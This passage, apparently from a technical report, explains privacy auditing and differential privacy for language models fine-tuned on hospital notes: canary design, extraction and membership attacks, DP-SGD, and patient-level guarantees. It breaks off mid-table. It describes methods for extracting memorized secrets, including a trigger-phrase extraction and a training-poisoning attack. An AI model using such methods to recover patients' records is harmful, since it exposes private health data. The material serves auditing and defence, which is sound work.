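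The measured lower bound on epsilon also depends on the statistical method. When Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a theoretical epsilon of at most 4, they obtained a lower bound of 1.8, even though they could observe every step of training. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that their method can underestimate the true value even when every setting is carefully tuned. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared methods on image classifiers with a theoretical epsilon of 8. The original one-run method gave about 3.3, a later refinement gave 4.7, and their own gave 6.7. Their method gave a higher figure because it uses each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess, and assumes that the scores follow bell curves. It also requires access to the gradients, the adjustments computed at each training step. A hospital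 that trains its own model has this access, but its partner hospitals do not.

### How the choice of canary changes the result

Developers have often planted strings of random tokens as canaries, found little memorization, and concluded that their models were safe. Yet other researchers have extracted training text from large models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the discrepancy to the choice of canary, because a random string may be hard to memorize and attackers recover whatever the model memorized best.

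"Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models" describes canaries made from a passage of ordinary text followed by a single token that was very rare in the fine-tuning data. In a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an attack with a 1% false positive rate detected 49.6% of these canaries, compared with 4.2% of the earlier type. If empirical epsilon is calculated as the natural log of the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, it would be 3.9 with the new canaries and 1.4 with the old. Neither number describes the model's true limit, because the researchers trained it without differential privacy and it had no guarantee. For a model with a theoretical epsilon of 4, the new canaries gave a lower bound of about 1.

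In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) used Gemma 3 to write the canaries. They asked it for realistic office emails from an energy company and raised the temperature so that it chose improbable words more often. At a temperature of 0.8 the emails look ordinary, while at 2.0 they begin sensibly and then drift into nonsense. The researchers planted 3,000 of these emails among real ones from Enron, held back another 3,000, and fine-tuned the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 with LoRA.

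Canaries generated at high temperature were the easiest to detect, and in some sets the planted emails could be perfectly separated from the held-back ones. Canaries made of purely random tokens were harder to detect in most tests, even though they were stranger. A small LoRA adapter seems unable to learn text that is too different from what the base model would write. In tests on a smaller Gemma 3 model, the best temperature was between 0.8 and 1.0 for the smallest adapter and 2.0 for the largest.

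Detecting a canary and extracting its text also required different canary designs. When the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten, canaries generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best. For the record-number clause, the hospital should therefore plant numbers in notes that look fairly normal. Stranger canaries would be better for testing whether training leaves any trace of a record.

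Poorly chosen canaries, or planted test records, can make an unsafe model look safe. Mitchell and colleagues trained a model with so little added noise that its formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless. They set the alarm threshold at 75% of canaries detected with 25% false positives. The temperature-based canaries crossed it, while real emails, random tokens, rare word pairs and fill-in-the-blank personal details all stayed below.

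Canaries can also be optimized by computer. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained an image model and adjusted the canary images so that the model would do well on them if it had been trained on them and badly if it had not. They then audited models with a theoretical epsilon of 8. On one set of color photographs, the fine-tuned model's empirical epsilon was 0.69 with ordinary images and 1.21 with optimized ones. On handwritten digits, it rose from 0.32 to 1.47. Even the higher figures are far below 8, and the audit cannot show whether a better attack would close the gap or the theoretical limit is too pessimistic.

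### How many copies make a secret extractable

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) directly tested how repetition affects extraction. They took 800 email addresses and telephone numbers, each with the text that came before it, and put between one and 50 copies of each into the fine-tuning data. They left another 1,000 out of the data. They then trained four small models on the data for three passes with LoRA. The attacker gave each model the preceding text, and an extraction counted if the model's answer contained the address or number.

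With ten copies of each secret, Llama 3.2 leaked 64.4% of the secrets and Gemma 2 leaked 88.1%. Gemma 3 leaked almost none at ten copies, but it leaked 7.7% at 20 and 61.7% at 50. The fourth model, VaultGemma, was originally trained with differential privacy, but this did not protect the data used to fine-tune it, and it leaked 45.8% of the secrets at 50 copies.

Each level of repetition used different secrets, so the most repeated ones might have been easier to memorize anyway. To check, the researchers gave Gemma 2 the same 50 secrets at every level. The extraction rate rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

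If a patient's record number appeared in all ten of their notes, the example hospital would train on it 30 times, as often as these models trained on a secret that had ten copies. Depending on the model, that could leak the record numbers of almost no patients or of more than half. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained their models to supply missing private details, which probably made extraction easier than it would be from a model that drafts discharge letters. Still, the hospital cannot assume that the number of copies that is safe for one model is safe for another.

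The researchers also trained each model with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 5. This method limits the size of each example's gradient (clipping) and then adds random noise. They made 9,600 extraction attempts, covering 800 secrets in four models with three training runs each, and none succeeded. Sampling ten random answers per secret also recovered nothing. Only 80 of the secrets had 50 copies, so for any one model, the extraction rate at that level could still be as high as about 3.7%. The formal guarantee is also weaker for these secrets, because it protects one training example and each of them appeared in 50.

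Clipping without noise was unreliable. It cut Llama's extraction rate at 20 copies from 94.7% to 38.7%, but at 50 copies the model revealed every secret. In Gemma 3, clipping raised the rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

The noise lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing is right about a third of the time. Llama's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and Gemma 2's fell from 86.5% to 73.8%.

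Noor and colleagues then checked whether membership scores could identify the secrets that leaked. In a broader set of tests, their strongest membership attack separated training secrets from held-back ones with an AUC above 0.96 for several models. But its AUC for predicting which training secrets a model would reveal was 0.54, barely better than chance. Exposure predicted leaks somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.69. The researchers calculated exposure by ranking each secret against held-back secrets from other texts, so the score partly reflected how predictable each text was. Ranking each secret against alternative values in the same sentence, as Carlini and colleagues did, might predict leaks better. Either way, a hospital cannot use a membership score to decide which patients are safe from extraction.

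### A random label for every patient

Most canary tests use a separate set of artificial records, but a test can also attach a random secret to every real patient's record. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, did this at Imperial College London with 228,508 patients from the de-identified MIMIC-IV database. Their model, similar in design to GPT-2 but with only 49.5 million weights, learned from sequences of medical codes. They randomly assigned label A to half the patients and label B to the other half, and added the label to the end of each patient's record. Because the labels were random, medical knowledge could not help the model predict them.

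After training, the researchers gave the model a patient's whole record and measured which label it favored. The AUROC for recovering the labels rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 when the model performed best on held-out records. For patients outside the training data, it was 0.500, the level expected by chance.

The effect on a typical patient was tiny. At its best-performing point, the model gave the correct label an average probability of about 50.4%. The effect was still measurable because there were so many patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.547 to 0.551. Only a modest group of patients showed stronger effects. The share of patients for whom the model gave the correct label a probability above 55% was 3.6 percentage points higher than the share for whom it gave the wrong label a probability that high.

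The researchers also ran the kind of positive control that Balachandran's check of the Osler model lacked. They trained the same kind of model on 1,000 patients until it was badly overfit. It recovered those patients' labels with an AUROC of 1.000 and performed at chance for everyone else.

The labels also revealed memorization that an attack on real diagnoses missed. At the same point in training, the researchers gave the model the shortest opening that distinguished each patient with depression from everyone else in the training data. The diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside the training data, so this attack found no sign of a leak.

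The result may understate the risk of leaking record numbers. Memorizing a label reduces the sum inside the loss by at most ln 2, or about 0.7, while memorizing a random six-digit number reduces it by 13.8, so training pushes the model much harder to store the number. But the test supplied each patient's entire record, which few attackers would have. The researchers also put the labels into a separately trained copy of their model and did not test the original for them. The copy is a reasonable guide because its losses were almost identical to the original's.

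### Generated health records

A hospital might keep its model private and release only artificial patient records that the model generated. These records may still contain information about real patients in the training data.

Existing tests of synthetic health record generators are hard to compare because their methods differ. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) reviewed four well-known generators, all of which came with membership inference results. One evaluation trained a second model to recognize members. Another labeled the half of the patients closest to the generated records as members, however far away they were. A third ignored the order of medical events, and the fourth compared records position by position. All four reported averages, which could hide a few exposed patients.

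The paper proposes giving each patient a random label, as in the larger Imperial study, and demonstrates the idea on a model deliberately overfit to 1,000 patients. Given enough of a training patient's history, this model also reproduced the next 100 codes almost perfectly. It was often very confident about the labels of patients outside its training data but was right only half the time, so high confidence about one patient is not evidence that the model memorized that patient. Nearly all the training patients had the maximum label score, so the experiment could not show whether more of a patient's medical history can be extracted when the score is higher.

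These labels test the generator, but outsiders would see only its output. Mitchell and colleagues tested that output by generating 100,000 emails from each fine-tuned model, training a second model on those emails alone, and checking whether the second model favored the canaries planted in the first model's training data. This table shows how many planted canaries they detected at a 1% false positive rate when each canary had appeared ten times. The last column gives empirical epsilon, calculated with the simple formula and without confidence limits.

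| Canary | Detected | ln(TPR/FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2.4% | 0.9 |
| Real emails | 12.3% | 2.5 |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 17.2% | 2.8 |
| Generated at temperature 2.0 | 32.7% | 3.5 |
| Generated at temperature 3.0 | 24.3% | 3.2 |

An older attack, which counts pairs of neighboring words in the generated emails, detected only 1.5% of the canaries from temperature 2.0. Auditors using it would have seen almost no leak in the same emails. The researchers did not run the three-copy test for real emails or random tokens. In the three-copy tests they did run, even the stronger attack detected less than 3% of the canaries.

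*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) found that canaries designed for testing a model are not the best for testing its output. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, however, high-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect in both kinds of test. A hospital that releases both a model and its output may therefore need only one set of canaries, but it should test the two separately.

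### From canaries to real patients

A canary test measures whether a model leaks the records of invented patients, so the hospital has to argue that real patients are no more exposed. The argument is weakest for unusual patients. If the invented patients have ten ordinary notes each, the result is weak evidence about someone with 80 notes, a rare disease and a record number that clinicians have pasted into every page. Carlini and colleagues advise using typical canaries to estimate average risk and very unusual ones to approximate the worst case. Because its promise covers every patient, the hospital should model some canaries on the patients with the most notes, the most copied text and the rarest conditions.

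The canaries should also be in the model that the hospital releases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting them in the final training run, so that the hospital doesn't have to train a second model for testing or show that it is like the released one. But the released model will then have been trained on invented patients. Canaries did not affect accuracy in the Smart Compose test, but many copies of the strangest emails made Gemma 3 somewhat worse at predicting real emails. Invented patients with random diagnoses could teach a medical model false associations. The hospital can reduce that risk by keeping the medical content plausible and making only the record numbers random.

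If the model is already finished, identifiers in the real data may be able to replace canaries. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) uses random strings that occur naturally in training data, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. Anyone who knows the format can generate more of these strings for comparison. A hospital's record numbers might work the same way. The example hospital could use the released model to rank each patient's true number among the million possibilities, which would give an exposure score for all 10,000 real patients. If the hospital issued the numbers in order, a visit date could narrow the range, so the comparison should use only numbers from the same period. This method does not work for HIV status, which is neither random nor independent of the rest of the record.

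Canaries are useful to a regulator because invented patients have no privacy to protect. The hospital can give an outside auditor the complete list, including the coin flips, and the auditor can repeat the test without seeing any real records.

The auditor could rely more on a bad result than on a good one. If the model readily reveals the numbers of ordinary invented patients, the hospital has little basis for claiming that real numbers are safe. Mitchell and colleagues call a low-leakage audit "necessary but often insufficient" for considering a model private. An empirical epsilon of 1 would contradict a claim that the true value is 0.5, at the test's level of confidence. It would still be compatible with a true value of 4, or with a model that has no privacy guarantee.

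## What a differential privacy guarantee promises

Differential privacy (DP) sets an upper limit on how much a model can leak, whereas an audit can show that it leaks at least a certain amount. The limit follows from how the hospital trained the model, so it applies to every attack on the finished model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. How well the limit protects a patient depends on several choices that readers cannot determine from a published epsilon alone.

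### The definition

Training involves random choices, so the same notes can produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighboring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

Neighboring datasets differ in one unit of data, assumed for now to be everything in one patient's notes. $S$ might be all the models that give the record number 482913 when asked about that patient. The inequality then limits how much training on the patient's notes can raise the probability of producing such a model. If delta is zero, the probability can grow by a factor of at most 2.7 at an epsilon of 1, 148 at an epsilon of 5 and 2,981 at an epsilon of 8. Delta is a small extra allowance for outcomes that exceed that factor.

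Epsilon describes the training procedure, so nobody can calculate it by examining a finished model. A regulator needs the training code and settings, or the word of someone who has checked them.

The guarantee requires few assumptions about the attacker. It holds whatever outside information the attacker has, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, counts this as its main strength. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee also still holds after any later processing that does not use the patients' data again. The same guarantee therefore applies whether the attacker has a text-only interface, one that returns token probabilities, or a downloaded copy of the weights.

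Researchers use two definitions of neighboring datasets. Under add-or-remove, one dataset contains the patient and the other does not. Under replacement, both datasets have the same size, but one patient's data differs between them. Replacing a patient amounts to removing one and adding another, so an add-or-remove guarantee with an epsilon of 5 ensures only an epsilon of 10 under replacement. If an attestation omits the definition, its epsilon is ambiguous by this factor of two.

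### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced its current form. For each example, ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight, and then moves the weights according to the average gradient. DP-SGD limits how much each example can contribute to that average and adds random noise to obscure the contribution. If the example hospital protected single notes, each training step would go as follows.

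1. Sample a random batch. Every note has the same small chance of entering it. At 1%, the batch contains about 1,000 of the 100,000 notes.
2. Clip each note's gradient. If the gradient is longer than a threshold $C$, the program shrinks it to length $C$. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add noise. The program draws the noise for each number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$, divides the result by the expected batch size and adjusts the weights.
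4. Update the total privacy loss. A program called a privacy accountant keeps track of how much all the steps so far could have revealed.

Suppose $C$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 4. One note can move the sum by at most 1, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4. A pattern that all 1,000 notes share could move the sum by up to 1,000, or 250 times that standard deviation. The model can therefore still learn how clinicians describe diabetes, but it has great difficulty learning a number that occurs in one note.

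The reported epsilon depends as much on the accounting method as on the noise. The simplest method adds up the epsilons of all the steps, and the total soon becomes too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues obtained a much smaller total by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss. For 10,000 steps with 1% sampling, a $\sigma$ of 4 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, their method gives an epsilon of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 for the best earlier general method. The improvement comes entirely from a tighter proof, with no change to the training or the noise. Those 10,000 steps are 100 passes through the data. The example hospital makes three passes, or 300 steps, so it could reach a similar epsilon with less noise.

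The proof by Abadi and colleagues assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. They note that, for efficiency, software usually shuffles the examples once and cuts the list into batches. An epsilon calculated for random sampling does not automatically apply to shuffled data, so a regulator should ask how the batches were formed.

### From epsilon to the risk for one patient

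If the hospital had trained the model without a patient's notes, an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing that patient's six-digit record number. If delta is zero and the guarantee covers each patient's complete set of notes, training on the notes can multiply that chance by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At an epsilon of 5, the chance is at most about 148 in a million.

The chance of a lucky guess over the 1,000 queries in the record-number clause is about 0.1% if each answer contains at most one number. At an epsilon of 5, this chance could rise to 14.8%, above the clause's 1% limit. Guaranteeing that limit requires $e^{\varepsilon}$ to be at most 10, so epsilon can be at most about 2.3.

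HIV status needs a different calculation because the attacker starts with a reasonable guess. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after seeing the model} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{model} \mid \text{patient has HIV}]}{\Pr[\text{model} \mid \text{patient does not}]}.$$

Under replacement, the two datasets compared in this fraction are neighbors, so the fraction is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Since 1% of the hospital's patients have HIV, the prior odds are 1 to 99. At an epsilon of 5, they can rise to 148 to 99, a probability of 60%. Under add-or-remove, getting from one dataset to the other takes two steps, removing the patient's record and adding the altered one, so the fraction can be as high as $e^{2\varepsilon}$.

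| Epsilon | Record number, one guess | Record number, 1,000 guesses | Belief in HIV, replacement | Belief in HIV, add-or-remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 0.27% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 in a million | 0.74% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 5 | 148 in a million | 14.8% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 0.3% | no useful limit | 97% | over 99.9% |

These figures are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve far less. But the guarantee alone doesn't justify an attestation of stronger protection than the table shows. An epsilon of 8 gives good protection against a single guess at a record number but almost none against an inference about a patient's HIV status.

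The hospital's HIV clause allows the attacker's estimate to rise by at most one percentage point. For an attacker who starts at 1%, meeting that limit requires an epsilon of about 0.7 under replacement or 0.35 under add-or-remove. An attacker who knows some of the patient's medical history might start at 50%, and keeping that estimate below 51% requires an epsilon of about 0.04 under replacement. Training with that much noise would probably produce a poor model. The hospital could instead write the clause in terms of odds, for example that the model may at most double the attacker's odds that a patient has HIV. A single epsilon, ln 2 or about 0.7, would cover every starting estimate.

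### What delta adds

With a nonzero delta, the chance of guessing a record number is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the original chance, plus delta. If the original chance is one in a million, a delta of $10^{-5}$ raises the limit for one guess only from 148 to 158 in a million at an epsilon of 5. At an epsilon of 1, the same delta raises the limit from 2.7 to 12.7 in a million, so delta accounts for most of the limit.

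Delta matters more when many patients are at risk. With a delta of $10^{-5}$, the definition permits a procedure that publishes each patient's notes with probability $10^{-5}$ and otherwise reveals nothing. Among 10,000 patients, this procedure would expose at least one about 10% of the time. Delta should therefore be well below one divided by the number of patients, which is $10^{-4}$ for the example hospital. At $10^{-6}$, the chance of exposing anyone would be about 1%.

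The noise in DP-SGD makes outcomes gradually less likely the more they reveal, and it does not cause anyone's notes to be published at random. Delta allows for a small probability of outcomes more revealing than epsilon permits. The same training run therefore has many valid pairs of epsilon and delta, and a developer can report a smaller epsilon by choosing a larger delta.

### Notes, segments and patients

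So far the unit of privacy has been the patient, but DP-SGD software normally protects one training example. That example may be a note or only part of one, because developers often split long texts to fit the model. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua et al., 2024) examines this difference and gives patients with several medical records as an example of where it matters.

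If a guarantee protects single notes, then a patient with $k$ notes has a weaker one:

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Removing ten notes means moving through ten neighboring datasets in turn, and each step can multiply a probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$. For the hospital's patients, an epsilon of 1 per note becomes 10 per patient, and a delta of $10^{-5}$ grows by a factor of about 12,800, to 0.13. The guarantee then allows up to a 15% chance of guessing a record number in one try. The per-note figures would put that limit at about one in 79,000. Starting from a delta of $10^{-9}$ would keep the patient's delta near $10^{-5}$, but epsilon would still be 10. More exact formulas for DP-SGD give somewhat stronger guarantees.

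Averages do not show which patients have the weakest protection. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender contributed two emails and the most prolific contributed 5,049. Hospital records are also spread unevenly across patients, and people with chronic illnesses, who have the most to lose from a disclosure, tend to have the most notes.

### Training with patient-level protection

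A hospital can protect whole patients in two ways. One is to keep at most $k$ notes from each patient and add enough noise to cover all $k$. This needs few changes to existing software, but it discards data. The other is to sample patients instead of notes. At each step, the program draws a batch of patients, averages the gradients of some of each patient's notes, clips each patient's average and adds noise.

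Sampling patients also limits the effect of copied text. If clinicians paste the same sentence into all ten of a patient's notes, it can dominate that patient's average. But the program clips the average as a whole, so the copies cannot give the patient more influence on a training step than someone with a single note can have.

The main drawback of protecting patients rather than individual notes is that there are fewer of them, so a batch of the same size includes a larger share. A batch of 1,000 contains 10% of the hospital's patients, compared with 1% of its notes. By the approximate formula of Abadi and colleagues, keeping the same epsilon over the same number of steps therefore takes about ten times as much noise. With a batch of 100 patients, the noise could stay the same, but it would distort the average more because there would be only 100 contributions.

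Chua and colleagues measured the cost in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing, so lower is better. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model with LoRA and protected each email sender or each summarized book as a unit:

| Epsilon | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
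| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |

Using DP at all causes most of the loss in performance. On the emails, perplexity rises by almost 10 between no DP and an epsilon of 8, and by about 5 between 8 and 1. A hospital that has accepted the loss at an epsilon of 8 may therefore find the further loss at an epsilon of 1 acceptable. The two datasets differ greatly, so a hospital can't use either to predict the loss on clinical notes.

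Sampling users was slightly better than limiting each user's records in almost every comparison, though the gap never exceeded 0.2. When Chua and colleagues limited the records, the best limit depended on epsilon. Five randomly chosen emails per sender gave better results than ten at an epsilon of 1, because covering ten required more noise, but ten were better at an epsilon of 8. They also examined a more advanced algorithm that needs less noise when different users' gradients are very similar, but the gradients in both datasets were about ten times too spread out for it to help.

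### When differential privacy prevents extraction

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out exactly when a DP guarantee keeps extraction below a chosen risk. Their attacker can send any number of prompts, read the token probabilities and then submit a list of $m$ guesses. Let $\kappa$ be the best chance of success that $m$ guesses could have without the secret's record in the training data. The attacker's average chance of success is then at most

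$$e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta.$$

The record-number figures above come from this rule. Che and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve it in general when delta is zero, because for some secrets and some private procedures, an attacker does as well as the limit allows or, when the chance of success is high, as well as a slightly stricter form of the limit allows.

The rule leads to a test that the hospital can apply before training. The min-entropy of a secret, $H_\infty$, measures how hard its most likely value is to guess. If that value has probability $p$, the min-entropy is $-\log_2 p$ bits. With delta at zero, extraction stays at or below a risk $\tau$ of up to 50% whenever

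$$H_\infty \ge \varepsilon\log_2 e + \log_2\frac{m}{\tau}.$$

A random six-digit record number has 19.9 bits of entropy. With an epsilon of 5, keeping the risk from one guess within 1% requires 13.8 bits (7.2 for epsilon and 6.6 for the risk limit), so the record number passes easily. Allowing 1,000 guesses raises the requirement to 23.8 bits, and the record number fails. Lowering epsilon to 2 reduces the requirement to 19.5 bits, so it passes again.

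An attacker's other knowledge can reduce the number of bits left to guess. If the hospital issues record numbers in order and a visit date narrows the possibilities to 1,000, the number has only 10 bits left, which is too few at an epsilon of 5 even for one guess. Repetition raises the number of bits needed, because $k$ copies in separately protected notes multiply the epsilon term by $k$. At an epsilon of 1 per note, a number that appears in all ten of a patient's notes needs 21.1 bits for one guess, more than any six-digit number has.

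HIV status cannot pass the test at any epsilon above zero, because the test requires more than one bit of min-entropy and a yes-or-no secret has at most one. HIV status has only about 0.015 bits, since an attacker who guesses "negative" for every patient is right 99% of the time. For HIV status, the hospital has to rely on the limit on the attacker's odds.

### Why some researchers say that DP does not stop extraction

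Liu and colleagues argue that DP limits how far training changes a model but not what an attacker can extract from it. Che and colleagues show that if a DP model reveals a secret more often than the risk limit allows, the secret must have been fairly easy to guess beforehand. Both can be right, because DP can still prevent the extraction of secrets that are hard to guess.

What counts as "fairly easy" depends on epsilon. For an attack to succeed half the time at an epsilon of 1, the attacker must already have had at least an 18% chance of success. At an epsilon of 8, that minimum falls to about 1 in 6,000. The reconciliation is reassuring for a small epsilon, but much less so for the larger values that some developers report.

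Che and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simple data release that had an epsilon of 1. An attacker recovered an easily guessed secret 41% of the time, but four guesses without the release would have succeeded 35.5% of the time. The attacker recovered a 10-bit secret only 1% of the time. They found the same pattern with a language model trained at an epsilon of 4. Guessing from context alone was right 32.1% of the time for planted secrets below the 9.1 bits that their test required, but never for 39 secrets above that level. Extracting an easily guessed planted secret therefore does not disprove a DP claim.

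*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who tampers with training so that the model memorizes records the attacker has never seen. It concludes that DP as developers currently use it does not stop the attack. Tampering with other people's records does not by itself break the guarantee, since Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls all the rest of the training data. If such an attack often recovers a secret that is hard to guess, a regulator should ask whether epsilon was large, the secret appeared in many protected units, or the training did not satisfy DP, because at least one of these is true.

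The limit also covers prompts that no tester would think to try. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two models without DP on documents in which a secret followed a rare trigger phrase. Prompting with the trigger recovered the secret in at least 98% of attempts, but prompting with the opening of the secret's record never did, so a standard extraction test would have found nothing. A DP guarantee would have limited extraction through the trigger too, although less tightly because the secret appeared in many training documents.

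### What the guarantee leaves out

A patient-level guarantee protects only what a patient's own notes add to the model. Information about the same patient can still reach the model or its users in other ways.

- Other people's records. A woman's notes may mention that her brother has HIV, and a mother's chart may contain her newborn's record number. If one fact appears in the notes of two patients, the guarantee for that fact has twice the epsilon. A doctor whose name appears in thousands of patients' notes has practically no protection.
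- Patterns in the population. The model may learn that a certain drug combination is prescribed almost only for HIV. Anyone who knows that a patient takes it can then infer the diagnosis, even if the hospital never trained on that patient's notes. The hospital's HIV clause does not count such inferences as leaks.
- The base model's earlier training. Private fine-tuning covers the hospital's notes only. If the developer of the base model trained it on a web page containing stolen medical records, the fine-tuned model may still reproduce them.
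- Text supplied at query time. When a doctor pastes a chart into a prompt, the model can repeat any part of it. If the system stores prompts or adds old notes to new ones, other users may see that text too.
- Other releases. If the hospital trains versions 1.0 and 1.1 on the same patients, each with an epsilon of 2, someone with access to both versions faces a combined epsilon of up to 4. A third version trained without DP would have no limit at all.

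The problem of other people's records is especially hard to solve in clinical text. Each row in a table usually belongs to one person, but Near and Darais (2023) warn in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that it is often unclear whom a piece of free text belongs to, which can make it difficult or impossible to define a meaningful unit of privacy. The hospital can group notes by record number, but it should state that the guarantee then covers each patient's own file and not every mention of the patient in other files.

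### Evaluating a guarantee

Near and Darais wrote the draft guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the final version in March 2025 after making the wording more precise. The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, in which each layer depends on those beneath it. Epsilon is at the top, above the unit of privacy. Further down are software correctness, system security, assumptions about whom to trust, and the way the organization collects its data.

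The draft reports a consensus that epsilon values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many organizations use values between 1 and 20, but experiments have shown that values near 20 do not always provide meaningful privacy. The draft describes the unit of privacy as more important than epsilon in many ways and recommends protecting the whole person by default. By that standard, an epsilon of 3 per patient is a better basis for the hospital's attestation than an epsilon of 1 per note.

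The draft also recommends that organizations publish the original privacy parameters along with epsilon and delta. In its example, the same guarantee has an epsilon of 1.45 at a delta of $10^{-2}$ and 4.39 at a delta of $10^{-20}$. Both pairs are correct, but a reader who saw only the epsilons would think they described different levels of protection.

For DP-SGD, a more informative description is Gaussian DP. Its single parameter, $\mu$, compares the attacker's task with deciding which of two bell curves a number came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centers are $\mu$ apart. The privacy blog Ted is writing things explains that this describes DP-SGD very precisely. Che and colleagues give the matching limit on extraction, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve:

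$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\mu\right).$$

Whether the hospital meets its own clause can depend on whether the risk is calculated from $\mu$ or from epsilon and delta. A $\mu$ of 1 corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.4 at a delta of $10^{-5}$. For the same model, the chance of revealing a patient's record number in 1,000 answers is at most 8.0% when calculated from epsilon and delta, but at most 1.8% when calculated from $\mu$. The clause's 1% limit requires a $\mu$ of about 0.76, which the hospital would report as an epsilon of 3.2. Calculating from epsilon and delta would have required an epsilon of 2.3, and therefore more noise than necessary.

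A privacy guarantee for the final training run may not cover the tuning that came before it. Developers usually try several learning rates and clipping thresholds on the same data and keep the best model. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, emphasizes that a complete privacy statement includes this tuning. If the hospital made ten runs with an epsilon of 1 each and chose among them, simple addition gives a total epsilon of up to 10. It could avoid most of that increase by choosing its settings on public or synthetic notes.

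Mistakes in the code can also invalidate the proof, so the draft advises organizations to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own. The guarantee assumes that the original notes stay secure, because it can't protect patients if someone steals the notes from the hospital's server.

The noise may also reduce the model's accuracy more for people with rare diseases or from small minorities than for other patients, because patterns that appear in only a few patients' notes are harder to distinguish from the noise. Near and Darais show a similar gap for a simple classifier trained on US census data, which was less accurate for minority groups than for the majority at every epsilon they plotted. The hospital should therefore report accuracy separately for these patient groups.

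For the example hospital, a statement that a regulator could check might read:

The hospital fine-tuned version 1.0 with DP-SGD on the notes of 10,000 patients. The guarantee covers adding or removing all of one patient's notes. Its Gaussian DP parameter is 0.76, equivalent to an epsilon of 3.2 at a delta of $10^{-5}$. The hospital sampled patients at random, as the calculation assumes, used a public library for training and privacy accounting, and chose all settings on synthetic notes. If a patient's record number appears only in that patient's notes and is otherwise unpredictable, there is at most a 1% chance that 1,000 answers, each containing one number, will include it. The guarantee is too weak to establish the HIV clause. It does not cover mentions of a patient in other patients' notes, the base model's earlier training data or text that users enter.

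## Differentially private training tried on medical text

Four groups have trained models on medical text with differential privacy and measured both usefulness and leakage. All four protected single training examples, usually one note each, so the guarantee for a patient with several notes is weaker than the published epsilon.

### Diagnosis coding

Hospitals label each stay with standard diagnosis codes for billing and statistics. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compares private ways of training a model to assign these codes. Dufour and Duncan used 44,778 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, cut each to 512 tokens, and had the model predict which of the 50 most common codes applied. The codes came from ICD-9, an older version of the International Classification of Diseases. Every final model was a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with a LoRA adapter.

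The simplest method trained the small model directly with DP-SGD. Another used DP-SGD to train a larger model, then trained the small model on artificial summaries that the larger one generated. The most elaborate method, distillation, used two larger "teacher" models, each trained with half of the privacy budget. One teacher generated artificial summaries, the other scored every code for each summary, and the small "student" model was trained to match those scores. The student was not trained on any real notes, so the teachers' combined privacy guarantee also covers it.

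The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the correct codes that a model finds with the share of its chosen codes that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The same model trained without DP scored 0.521.

| Training method | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct DP-SGD | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
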